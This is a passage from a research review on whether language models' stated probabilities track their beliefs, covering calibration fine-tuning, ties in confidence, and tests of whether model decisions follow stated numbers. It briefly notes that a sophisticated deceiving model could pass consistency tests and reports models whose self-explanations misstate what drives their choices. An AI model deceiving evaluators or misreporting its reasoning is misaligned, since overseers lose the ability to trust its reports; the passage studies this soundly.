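where uᵢ is the expected reward for writing that value and *J* is the model's average reward. Suppose a model writes "95%" on nearly every question and "40%" only once in a thousand times. Even on a question where "40%" would earn far more, the push towards it is multiplied by 0.001. It is easier for the model to move from "95%" to "90%" everywhere, which reduces its average overconfidence without helping to distinguish good answers from bad. While RLCR was training Qwen3-8B, the ECE on the training questions did fall without an increase in AUROC. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

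*CALIBER* (2026) also warns that methods that improve only calibration (measured by ECE) or only order (measured by AUROC) can make the other worse. When Luo and colleagues trained a model with RLCR and tested it on unfamiliar types of question, the ECE of its stated confidence improved from 0.40 to 0.23, but accuracy among the most confident tenth of its answers fell from 59.1% to 53.5%. Accuracy among the most confident half hardly changed, so the problem was mostly at the top of the ranking.

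Luo and colleagues then designed a reward based on order alone. It ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence, then rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, with larger amounts nearer the top. On questions like those in training, the most confident tenth of the resulting model's answers were 66.0% correct, compared with 53.5% under RLCR. The new model's ECE was much worse, at 0.24 against 0.05. The reward doesn't depend on how high the stated numbers are, so it doesn't train them to match the success rate.

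Fine-tuning can also change a model's average stated confidence a lot while improving the order. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation and states its confidence at each step. Training with four different calibration rewards cut its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, compared with an actual success rate of 0.057. AUROC in the early steps rose by between 0.048 and 0.101, while the share of tasks it completed barely changed. Training that rewarded only the right format did not raise AUROC. The study notes that most of the fall in confidence came from learning that success was rare. The rise in AUROC means that the model also learned something about which attempts would fail.

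### Ceilings and ties

A model's stated numbers may barely rank its answers, which leaves fine-tuning little order to preserve. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to answer 1,000 trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer. The stated confidence was at the top of the scale in 97.7% of cases, and it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. If those top ratings were all the same number, about 95% of pairs of answers would be tied. A probe trained to recognise right answers from the network's activations reached 0.837, so the network contained information about correctness that the stated numbers hardly conveyed.

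Cacioli tried to fix this by fine-tuning. The model answered each training question ten times, and its target confidence rose with the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The first version used only questions that the model usually got right, so nearly all the targets were high. The fine-tuned model learned to state high confidence about everything, and its AUROC fell to 0.509.

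A second version, which Cacioli had not planned in advance, included the questions that the model got wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now stated almost only 5% or 95%, about equally often, so about half of all pairs were still tied. A model can therefore reach a fairly high AUROC just by sorting its answers into two groups that differ in accuracy. The training also changed the answers themselves, lowering accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

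Ties affect answer frequency too. Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from a model that had been through preference training. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers meant essentially the same thing, so answer frequency could not rank those questions against each other. This figure changes considerably with a stricter or looser standard for "the same thing", but a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions also found frequent ties after fine-tuning. The base model repeated one answer all ten times on 1.0% of the questions, and the instruction-tuned version did so on 28.5%.

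Unlike the election rule, a change that creates ties cannot be undone. If fine-tuning taught a model to write "95%" for every claim it had previously put above 60%, no formula could recover the old numbers from the new ones. No two claims would have switched order, but the stated numbers would no longer show which of the tied claims the model had rated more likely, even if the network still distinguished them internally.

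### Training that changes only the expression

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tried to change how models express confidence without changing their answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the other answers agreed with each one. They then added a phrase to each answer to reflect its level of agreement, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and fine-tuned the model on these answers. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the fine-tuned model replied that it was "very likely" Woody Allen, while the original model had named him without a qualifier.

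The method worked well for OLMo2 13B, one of three models the researchers tested. The model's score for matching expressed confidence to answer frequency rose from 0.52, about what unrelated phrases would get, to 0.78. To check whether the answers had changed, they sampled 20 answers per question from each version of the model and compared how often each distinct answer appeared. The frequencies remained very close, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on any set of questions.

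This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can change reports of confidence while another measure of confidence stays nearly still. It makes a change of reporting a realistic possibility in the election example. However, answer frequency is a doubtful guide to credence, so the credences may have changed even though the frequencies barely did. The original model also rarely hedged, so most of its answers sounded equally certain, and training introduced distinctions between them rather than preserving an existing order.

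### Training that changes apparent beliefs

Fine-tuning a model's manner of speaking can have other effects too. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions took the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. The researchers presented new situations with six possible replies and recorded which reply the model gave the highest length-adjusted probability. This is a token-based measure, and the models did not state any probabilities.

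After training, the models chose replies that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question the training had not covered. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect. Models trained to react as if they were incapable were also three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly.

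Fine-tuning meant only to make a model sound modest could therefore change how often it answers. If its stated probabilities also fell, the cause might be a general change in how it rates its own abilities rather than a new estimate of each claim. Wu and colleagues did not measure stated probabilities, so it is not known whether these probabilities would fall too.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the network. Each model had to infer a user's preferences from earlier choices and recommend one of three flights. One version of Gemma 2 9B was fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal assistant that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and another on the flights that users actually wanted. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%,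 while the original model was near the one-third expected by chance.

The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user's preferences. Before the last round, the first version's beliefs differed from the ideal assistant's by 0.25 and the second version's by 0.40, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The original model showed almost no sign of such beliefs. Transferring the first version's beliefs into the second brought the second's recommendations closer to the ideal ones but did not make them match.

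Both kinds of fine-tuning thus seem to have changed the model's choices and something that affects those choices. The transfer experiment matters because it tests whether the model uses the information the probes detect. Training in this case taught the model a task it could not previously do, so a change in its beliefs is unsurprising. There is less reason to expect such a change from training on how to word a forecast.

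### How well the election case is documented

These results show that training often changes the level of the stated probabilities, sometimes by a great deal, and that it can improve their order, damage it or obscure it with ties. However, none of them compares a model's stated probabilities for the same claims, one by one, before and after fine-tuning. The numbers changed while the whole order demonstrably stayed the same only under temperature scaling, which does not change the network itself. The election case is therefore a reasonable idealisation of what fine-tuning might do, but these experiments do not establish that it happens.

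Researchers could test directly, with fairly few resources, whether fine-tuning preserves the order of a model's stated probabilities. They could ask for the probability of each of several hundred claims in separate conversations, repeat every question several times, and do the same with identical prompts after fine-tuning. They could then average the answers for each claim and calculate Kendall's tau between the two sets of averages. Random variation will reverse some close pairs even without training, so they would also need the tau between two batches of answers from the original model. If that baseline were 0.80, a tau of 0.79 after fine-tuning would mean that the test had detected no meaningful change in the order, while 0.50 would mean that training had rearranged it. They would need to count ties separately.

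Four claims are too few to show whether fine-tuning preserves their order. They can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but only eight of those rankings make "Adams or Baker wins" more likely than both "Adams wins" and "Baker wins". A model that respects this logical constraint would keep its original order one time in eight even if fine-tuning replaced its opinions about the election with random ones.

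## Whether decisions follow the stated number

The order of the four election claims does not reveal whether the model's credence in Adams is 10% or 30%, but some bets are worth taking only at the higher figure. Suppose a bet wins *r* dollars if Adams wins and loses one dollar otherwise. Someone whose credence in Adams is *p* can expect to gain p × r − (1 − p) dollars, which is more than nothing when

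p > 1 / (r + 1)

A model that tries to win as much as possible on average should therefore choose as follows:

| Winnings if Adams wins | Threshold | Choice at a credence of 10% | Choice at a credence of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 33.3% | Decline | Decline |
| $4 | 20% | Decline | Accept |
| $9 | 10% | Either | Accept |
| $19 | 5% | Accept | Accept |

The $4 bet separates the two cases. The same reasoning applies to a model that must answer a question or abstain, with a penalty for errors. *BAS* scores stated confidence by adding up the results of such decisions over a range of thresholds, so the score depends on the size of the stated numbers as well as their order.

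These thresholds apply only if we know the model's goal. A model that weighs losses more heavily than gains might decline the $4 bet even at 30%. Researchers can address this by giving the model a specific goal, or by looking for signs of belief that do not depend on its goals.

### Bets against a prediction market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told seven models what to aim for. They obtained the models' probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, both as stated numbers and from token probabilities. They then showed the models the market's probability for each question and asked them to bet some of an imaginary $100. In one version the aim was to maximise expected money, and in the other to maximise its expected logarithm, which favours smaller stakes. With the logarithm, the best share of one's money to bet on "yes"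 is

(p − m) / (1 − m)

where *m* is the market's probability and *p*, the bettor's own, is higher. A model that puts the probability at 0.554 when the market puts it at 0.454 should bet $18.30.

Six of the seven models always picked the right side in a practice market on a fair coin. On the real questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT-4o models bet on the other side more than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same side under both aims, so the bets were not random.

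One possible explanation is that the models bet on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives Adams a 30% chance of winning and the market price implies 20%, the good bet is on Adams, even though Adams will probably lose. The practice market could not reveal this mistake because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. If so, the models bet badly, but their stated numbers may still have reflected their confidence.

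Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments that depend only on how a model's confidence ranks from one answer to another. In one, a model could use a search tool when unsure of an answer. Models generally searched more when their confidence was lower, but the relation was moderate, and some combinations of model and confidence measure showed none. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which had bet badly, mostly kept the answers they were confident in and gave up the others. The rank correlation between their token-based confidence and how often they kept an answer was 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

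A model's calibration was only weakly correlated with how consistent its actions were with its confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17 across all the experiments. Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the state that guides a model's actions, or that there may be no fixed state to find. They think both probably contribute.

### Two conditions that do not depend on the model's aims

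*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions that a stated probability should meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. Neither condition relies on assumptions about the model's preferences.

**Sufficiency.** The stated number should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the model used information about their health that its number left out. In symbols, the condition is

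a ⊥ θ | p

which means that among cases with the same stated probability *p*, the action *a* carries no further information about the outcome *θ*. A model that acted at random would also meet this condition, so a second one is necessary.

**Monotonicity.** Choices should move with the stated number. As the stated risk rises, for example, a model might go from ruling a disease out, to deferring, to diagnosing it. Let *d*ₐ be how much more valuable action *a* is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model takes that action when it states *p*. The average

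Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ

should never fall as *p* rises, and it should increase whenever the mix of actions changes. The researchers do not need to know the values *d*ₐ, because they search for any values that would make the choices fit.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent meets both conditions if it truly holds the stated beliefs and chooses at least roughly in line with its expected utility, allowing for random mistakes, preferences the researchers cannot observe and a habit of sticking to a default. They also prove the converse, that if a model's reports and choices meet both conditions, such an agent could have produced them.

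The proofs assume that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Without this assumption, a model's diagnoses of heart disease in men over 50 could reflect a preference for diagnosing men over 50 rather than any belief about their hearts.

A model that meets both conditions may still not hold the belief it states. Yamin and colleagues describe such a result as closer to failing to disprove the model's stated belief than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated deceiver could also meet both conditions.

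### Results from four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models that a pediatrics expert had built. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times. The researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model could not adjust one to fit the other.

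All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of sufficiency. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table gives the reduction in squared error from adding the decision, which should be zero if the stated number is sufficient:

| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease |
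|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the gaps are small for the strongest models. That is fair for three of the tasks, but the averages obscure the results for heart disease, where DeepSeek-R1's decisions contained a good deal of information that its stated probabilities lacked.

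The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices moved strictly with the stated number. Six more were consistent with a weaker relation, in which choices sometimes stayed the same as the number rose but did not move the wrong way. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated monotonicity. No model showed the strict relation for diabetes. The test is somewhat lenient, since the researchers chose the values *d*ₐ that best fit each model's choices.

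Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent, using the law of iterated expectation. By this law, the probability that a patient is ill must equal the average of the probabilities for each possible value of some unknown detail, weighted by how likely each value is:

P(ill) = Σ P(ill | group j) × P(group j)

Suppose a model thinks a patient of unknown age is equally likely to be over or under 70. If it gives a 40% chance of heart disease for a patient over 70 and 20% for one under 70, then by the law of total probability it should give 30% when it does not know the age. The language models usually broke this law by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

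This separation makes sense because an agent can sincerely hold incoherent beliefs and act on them. For example, the fine-tuned model could still bet according to its incoherent probabilities for the election.

### Why the conditions cannot detect a change of scale

Suppose fine-tuning replaces every stated probability *p* with *f*(*p*), where *f* is strictly increasing, but doesn't change the model's decisions. If there are only two possible outcomes, such as ill and healthy, the new numbers meet both conditions if and only if the old ones did.

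Sufficiency compares patients who received the same number. Since *f* never turns two different numbers into one, the patients who all received 30% before fine-tuning still share a number afterwards, and no other patients have joined them. For every action and outcome, then,

Pr(a | θ, f(p)) = Pr(a | θ, p)

If the decisions revealed nothing more about illness within the old groups, they reveal nothing more within the new ones.

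For monotonicity, let *q\**ₐ be how often the model takes action *a* at each new number. The groups contain the same patients as before, so q\*ₐ(f(p)) = qₐ(p). If *p* is less than *p′*, then *f*(*p*) is less than *f*(*p′*), and

Σ q\*ₐ(f(p)) × dₐ = Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) × dₐ = Σ q\*ₐ(f(p′)) × dₐ

The values *d*ₐ that fitted the old numbers therefore fit the new ones too. The converse also holds, because the inverse of *f* is strictly increasing as well, so numbers that failed before a change of scale still fail after it.

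This is because a difference in values can offset a difference in beliefs. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a disease whenever she thinks its probability exceeds 20%. If her stated numbers followed the election rule, she would seem to diagnose at 35%. An observer who took those numbers at face value would still find her reasonable, but would conclude that she considers a missed case about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, when she actually considers it four times as bad.

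Meeting both conditions is therefore evidence that the stated numbers are in the same order as the beliefs behind the choices, but not that they match those beliefs in size. The evidence about order also depends on the small, reasonable assumption that diagnosing a disease is better when the patient has it. Without that assumption, *d*ₐ could take any values, and stated numbers in the reverse order of the beliefs would also meet both conditions.

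The argument also explains why the models still failed the test of sufficiency after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities to fit the true outcomes. No strictly increasing correction could have helped, because the missing information concerns differences between patients who received the same number.

With three or more outcomes, the expected value of an action is a weighted sum of several probabilities. Changing the scale of those probabilities can change which of two actions has the higher expected value, so it can affect monotonicity.

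### One hidden number behind sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder specified the payoffs in some of their prompts, so their experiment can also test size. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

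For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, in words or as a range. One asked for an ordinary decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for a decision, but four told the model to act if the probability reached a given threshold, four specified how much worse one error was than the other, and four offered a bet. The researchers matched these three versions by setting the threshold at 1 / (r + 1), with *r* equal to 2, 4, 9 or 19. For example, when *r* is 4, a 20% threshold, a missed case that is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins four points or loses one all call for the same decision.

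Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, for each case. They estimated *z* from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions, which is good evidence that the answers share a common source.

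The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models when the researchers applied them to a new subject or a new way of describing the payoffs. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Predicting what a weaker model will do seems to require knowing more about each situation.

For the best models, asking for a probability in a single question gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the researchers got by estimating *z* from all of a model's other answers. For weaker models, the stated probability predicted considerably less well.

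This supports stated probabilities more strongly than the medical results do, but it is mainly evidence about their order. The 90% figure depends on how well the predictions rank cases. Smolin and Wilder got similar results with a measure that also accounts for the size of the errors. However, they fitted a separate curve to relate *z* to each kind of decision, and such curves can largely correct for a distorted scale.

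### Whether choices change at the instructed threshold

The hidden number, *z*, cannot be used to test directly whether a model's stated probabilities are too high or too low, because Smolin and Wilder set its scale by assuming that the stated probability equals *z* on average. If fine-tuning raised the stated number for Adams from 10% to 30%, the estimate of *z* would tend to rise too, even if the model's credence had not changed.

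The test of size is where a model's decisions change. From its choices, the researchers estimated the value of *z* at which it was equally likely to act or not, and they compared this with the threshold in the instructions. Suppose a model's decisions followed its credences but its stated numbers followed the election rule. The switch would then come too late:

| Instructed threshold | Switching point if the stated numbers match the credences | Switching point if the stated numbers follow the election rule |
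|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 35% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Of the three models Smolin and Wilder use as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to switching its decision where the instructions said it should. The switching points of the weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B depended on how the prompt described the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision under a stated threshold, but the strongest models showed little of this effect.

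A distorted scale would not explain the difference between bets and thresholds, because it would move the switching point equally for both. Smolin and Wilder mention that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. On this view, a weaker model's stated number roughly indicates its confidence, but the model does not decide by comparing that number with the threshold.

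For the strongest models, these results are the best evidence that the size of the stated number matches whatever guides their decisions. But the highest threshold was 33.3%, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about higher numbers, such as the 55% for Clark.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that frontier models did not adjust how often they abstained. A model that acted on its confidence should abstain more as the penalty rises. This result is less favourable than Smolin and Wilder's, but their models judged events in the world rather than deciding whether to withhold their own answers. Training to be helpful might make a model reluctant to withhold an answer even when it follows instructions about payoffs well in other tasks.

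### Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation

Conflicting answers in separate conversations already suggested that a model may have no single credence in Adams. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, asks whether a belief belongs to the model itself, to the model with a certain system prompt, or to the model with a whole conversation in its context. If one model can play characters that act very differently, it may be better to think of it as a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs.

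Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters with a branching experiment. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without requiring a final number. They then continued the conversation five times from each piece of reasoning, asking for a probability each time. This gave 25 probabilities per case, in five groups that each shared the same reasoning.

About half of the variance in the numbers for a case came from differences between the groups. Some reasoning led the model to a higher probability and some to a lower one, although the facts were identical. The rest of the variance arose after the reasoning, when the model produced the number.

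In a second version, the models answered all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Probability answers predicted a decision better when they followed the same reasoning as the decision than when they followed different reasoning about the same case. But answers that followed different reasoning usually still helped predict the decision, so a model does seem to hold some of the same beliefs across conversations.

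A model that reasons before answering has something like a typical credence in Adams, which each conversation modifies. Researchers who repeat a question before and after fine-tuning therefore need to have the model reason afresh each time, because answers that follow the same reasoning are all influenced by whatever it happened to emphasise.

### Orderly choices with the wrong reasons

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tests a different kind of self-report, models' statements about which feature matters most in their decisions. Eight versions of four models chose between options with four features, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients would keep to the treatment. The researchers used earlier choices to estimate how much weight each feature carried. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the feature a model named as most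 important was the most influential one only 61.0% of the time.

Some of the mismatches were close calls between two important features. But in 314 cases where the feature the model named differed from the one the researchers had identified from their estimates, the researchers removed each in turn from the description. Removing the feature they had identified changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the feature the model had named. The models' choices were orderly, but their reports of what drove those choices were only partly accurate.

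This is a reason to be cautious about self-reports in general, but it is weak evidence against stated probabilities. A person can know that she is 70% confident that Clark will win without knowing whether her confidence comes from the polls or the economy.

### Models cannot be paid

In Jessica Hullman's dialogue, a listener objects that models "can't respond to incentives". Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs for the same reason. The tests by Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem because they require no payoffs, but without payoffs they cannot measure size.

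Yamin and colleagues tried one incentive, telling the models that they would be scored by squared error. Under that rule, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed by about as much as they vary when the same prompt is repeated. Llama's changed more than twice as much. The two stronger models may already have been giving their best estimates, or they may have ignored the incentive.

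Real payment may not be necessary, however. A financial adviser can say which bets suit a client without gaining anything from them. Smolin and Wilder's prompts likewise ask whether the model would recommend accepting a bet, so the model must apply its confidence to the payoffs but need not want the points. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The bets gave a readable signal of confidence, which plain yes-or-no predictions did not.

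This answers the objection if the aim is to test whether a model applies its stated confidence consistently. It does not satisfy Elliott's preference-based account of ratios, because on that account the meaning of "three times as confident" depends on what the agent itself values, and a recommendation to a client does not show what the model values.

### Models may only know how people talk about bets

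A model's answer to a bet might also reflect how people write about gambling and have little to do with its confidence. This was a serious problem in some older models. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their answers to questions about causes. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the request was shorter. Odds of 1:1 imply 50% confidence, but GPT-4o had probably misunderstood the question.

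Stronger models handle odds much better, as Smolin and Wilder's results show. But the study's prompts ask the model to reason before it chooses, so it could compare the 30% it would state for Adams with the 20% the bet requires. The bets would then measure only the model's reporting habits, as with the reference lottery.

Decisions that do not involve odds leave less room for such calculations. Yamin and colleagues asked for a diagnosis in two short lines, without mentioning probabilities or payoffs. This makes it harder to explain the agreement between the diagnoses and the stated probabilities as arithmetic, although a reasoning model could still estimate a probability before it replies. Without payoffs, however, these decisions can test only the order of the stated probabilities, not their exact values.

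A researcher could test whether the stated number is too high or too low by offering the bets on Adams in separate conversations, with reasoning switched off and only "accept" or "decline" as possible replies. This would make the model less likely to calculate its answers. The researcher would first have to check that the model handles similar bets on dice correctly under the same conditions. If the fine-tuned model passed that check, stated 30% for Adams and consistently declined to risk one dollar to win four, its choices would be evidence that 30% overstates its confidence.

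## What follows when the numbers move and the order stays

In the election example, fine-tuning raised the number for Adams from 10% to 30% but kept the four claims in the same order. It is tempting to conclude that the order reflects what the model thinks and the numbers do not. Written out, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning changed the stated probabilities.
2. It did not change their order.
3. The training gave the model no evidence about who will win.
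4. The model's credences therefore did not change.
5. The order therefore tracks the credal state, and the numbers do not.

The first three steps are premises and the last two are inferences. Any of the five can fail.

### Testing the premises

Whether the numbers really changed depends on how much a model's answers vary by chance. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, averaged five stated probabilities for each case and then asked for another in a new conversation, alongside a decision. If only chance separates the average from the later answer, the typical gap between them should be

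√(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the later answer and σ₂ that of each earlier one. If both are 5 percentage points, the gap is about 4.4 points. Adams's rise of 20 points is far larger than that, but Clark's fall of 5 points could easily be chance.

Whether the order stayed the same depends on which claims are on the list. Suppose the researcher also asks for the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red. The model can calculate this, and will probably say 20% both before and after fine-tuning. The stated probability for Adams then starts below 20% and ends above it, so the order of the five claims changes even though the order of the four election claims doesn't. The five claims would keep their order only if the model began to write 35% for the urn, which would be a mistake. A shift in stated numbers is therefore more likely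 to affect only claims whose probability the model can't calculate.

The third premise is false of much real training. Training for calibration gives a model evidence about its own reliability, for example that its forecasts are usually too extreme. A sensible forecaster would use such evidence. If events she gave a 10% chance had happened 30% of the time, she would have a reason to raise her credence in Adams to 30% without learning anything new about Adams.

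The credences might have changed even if the training provided no evidence. Alcohol can make a person surer of something without giving her any reason to be, and fine-tuning alters a network's parameters directly. Step 4 therefore assumes that a model changes its credences only in response to evidence. Stated probabilities, at least, can change without it. When Yamin and colleagues added payoffs to their questions, the stated probabilities of six small models that answered without reasoning moved by an estimated 16 to 24 points, after allowing for chance. The cost of a mistake is not evidence about whether an event will happen. Similarly, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that placing remarks about a model's performance before a question could raise the model's stated confidence without bringing that confidence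 closer to its token probabilities. Perhaps only the reports changed in these cases, but the argument is supposed to establish that.

### Why a stable order can still be wrong

If the credences did stay the same, at most one of the two sets of stated probabilities can match them on the ordinary scale. The model's credence in Adams may have been 10% all along, in which case training made an accurate report inaccurate, or 30% all along, in which case training corrected an inaccurate one. The change in the stated probabilities shows only that something besides the credences affects them.

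The argument also proves too much. The election rule preserves the ratios between gaps as well as the order, so by the same reasoning those ratios would track the credal state too. A rule that squared every number would have kept the order but changed the ratios. Which features survive depends on the training, so a feature's survival doesn't by itself show that it tracks the credal state.

An order can also be stable without being valid, because it may come from a fixed bias. Adams, Baker and Clark are in alphabetical order, so a model that gave higher numbers to names later in the alphabet would keep them in order through any training that didn't change that bias.

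The order tracks the model's credences only if it changes when they do. A researcher can test this by giving the model a reliable leaked count that puts Clark last, which should move Clark to the bottom of the order. She can also swap the candidates' names while keeping the polling figures in place, and the order should then follow the figures. An order that passes both tests is much better evidence of an underlying confidence ranking than one that only stays the same after fine-tuning.

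A belief's resistance to change is not a good measure of its strength. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* found that a belief's estimated probability typically explained less than half of the variation in how often it would survive new assumptions. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, those with lower survival scores usually changed more when a user challenged them. A claim may therefore keep its place in the order because the model's other beliefs support it well, while another claim with the same probability moves easily.

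### Four explanations of the same numbers

The stated probabilities before and after fine-tuning fit at least four explanations:

- Only reporting changed. The credences are still 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%.
- The credences changed with the numbers, to 30%, 35%, 40% and 55%.
- Both changed. For example, the credences may have moved a quarter of the way to 50%, and a new habit of reporting may have moved the stated numbers a third of the remaining way. Adams would go from 10% to a credence of 20%, which the model reports as 30%.
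- The model has no credences about the election, and the order reflects something else, such as how familiar each name is or how hard the question seems.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs evidence other than the stated numbers. The table gives predictions for the fine-tuned model. A bet at 2 to 1 is worth taking when the credence is above 33.3%.

| | Only reporting changed | Credences changed | Both changed | No credences |
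|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credences in Adams, Baker, "Adams or Baker", Clark | 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% | 30%, 35%, 40%, 55% | 20%, 27.5%, 35%, 57.5% | None |
| Red balls in 100 that match Adams | 10 | 30 | 20 | No stable number |
| Bets taken at 2 to 1 | Clark | Baker, "Adams or Baker", Clark | "Adams or Baker", Clark | No pattern that fits the payoffs |
| Internal state behind both reports and bets | Unchanged | Changed | Changed, but by less than the reports | None |
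| Question formats unlike those in training | Imply about 10% for Adams | Imply about 30% | Imply about 20% | Disagree with each other |
| Candidate most likely to lose | Adams | Adams | Adams | Possibly Clark |

The last row is an easy test for familiarity. If Clark comes first only because the name is familiar, Clark may also come first when the researcher asks who is most likely to lose.

The red-ball predictions assume that training didn't change the model's confidence about lotteries. If training moved all its credences towards 50%, as with Elliott's sceptical Sally, Adams would still match 10 red balls, but the model would take the bets in the "Credences changed" column. It would also accept odds of 2 to 1 on drawing a red ball when only 17 of the 100 were red.

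The prediction about question formats is the weakest. Training a model to write cautious percentages may also make it more cautious in words or odds, so agreement on 30% across formats would not show that its credence had changed. Disagreement is more informative, because if the model writes "30%" but also "about one chance in ten", the change probably affects only percentages.

### What training experiments suggest

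*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that the election example needs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks for which they knew the correct probabilities: estimating a probability from a table of data, forecasting hail, and judging from clinical notes whether a patient had a respiratory infection. They rewarded one version of the model only for stating accurate probabilities and another only for making good decisions.

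Rewarding the stated probabilities made them more accurate, but the model's decisions in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding the decisions improved them but barely improved the stated probabilities. The pattern was broadly the same in a Llama model.

Training can thus change what a model reports more than what it does, so "only reporting changed" and "both changed" are realistic explanations. But the experiment does not show which explanation is correct in the election case. Its rewards depended on the correct probabilities, so the training gave the model information about its subject, and the researchers did not test whether the order of the stated numbers stayed the same.

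Experiments on models' internal activations also suggest that stated confidence can change separately from accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. They then steered three models along a direction for stated confidence. On mathematics questions, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence was 64.7% without steering and ranged from 23.1% to 99.0% with it. The steering did not affect the model's solutions because it was applied only while the model rated its confidence.

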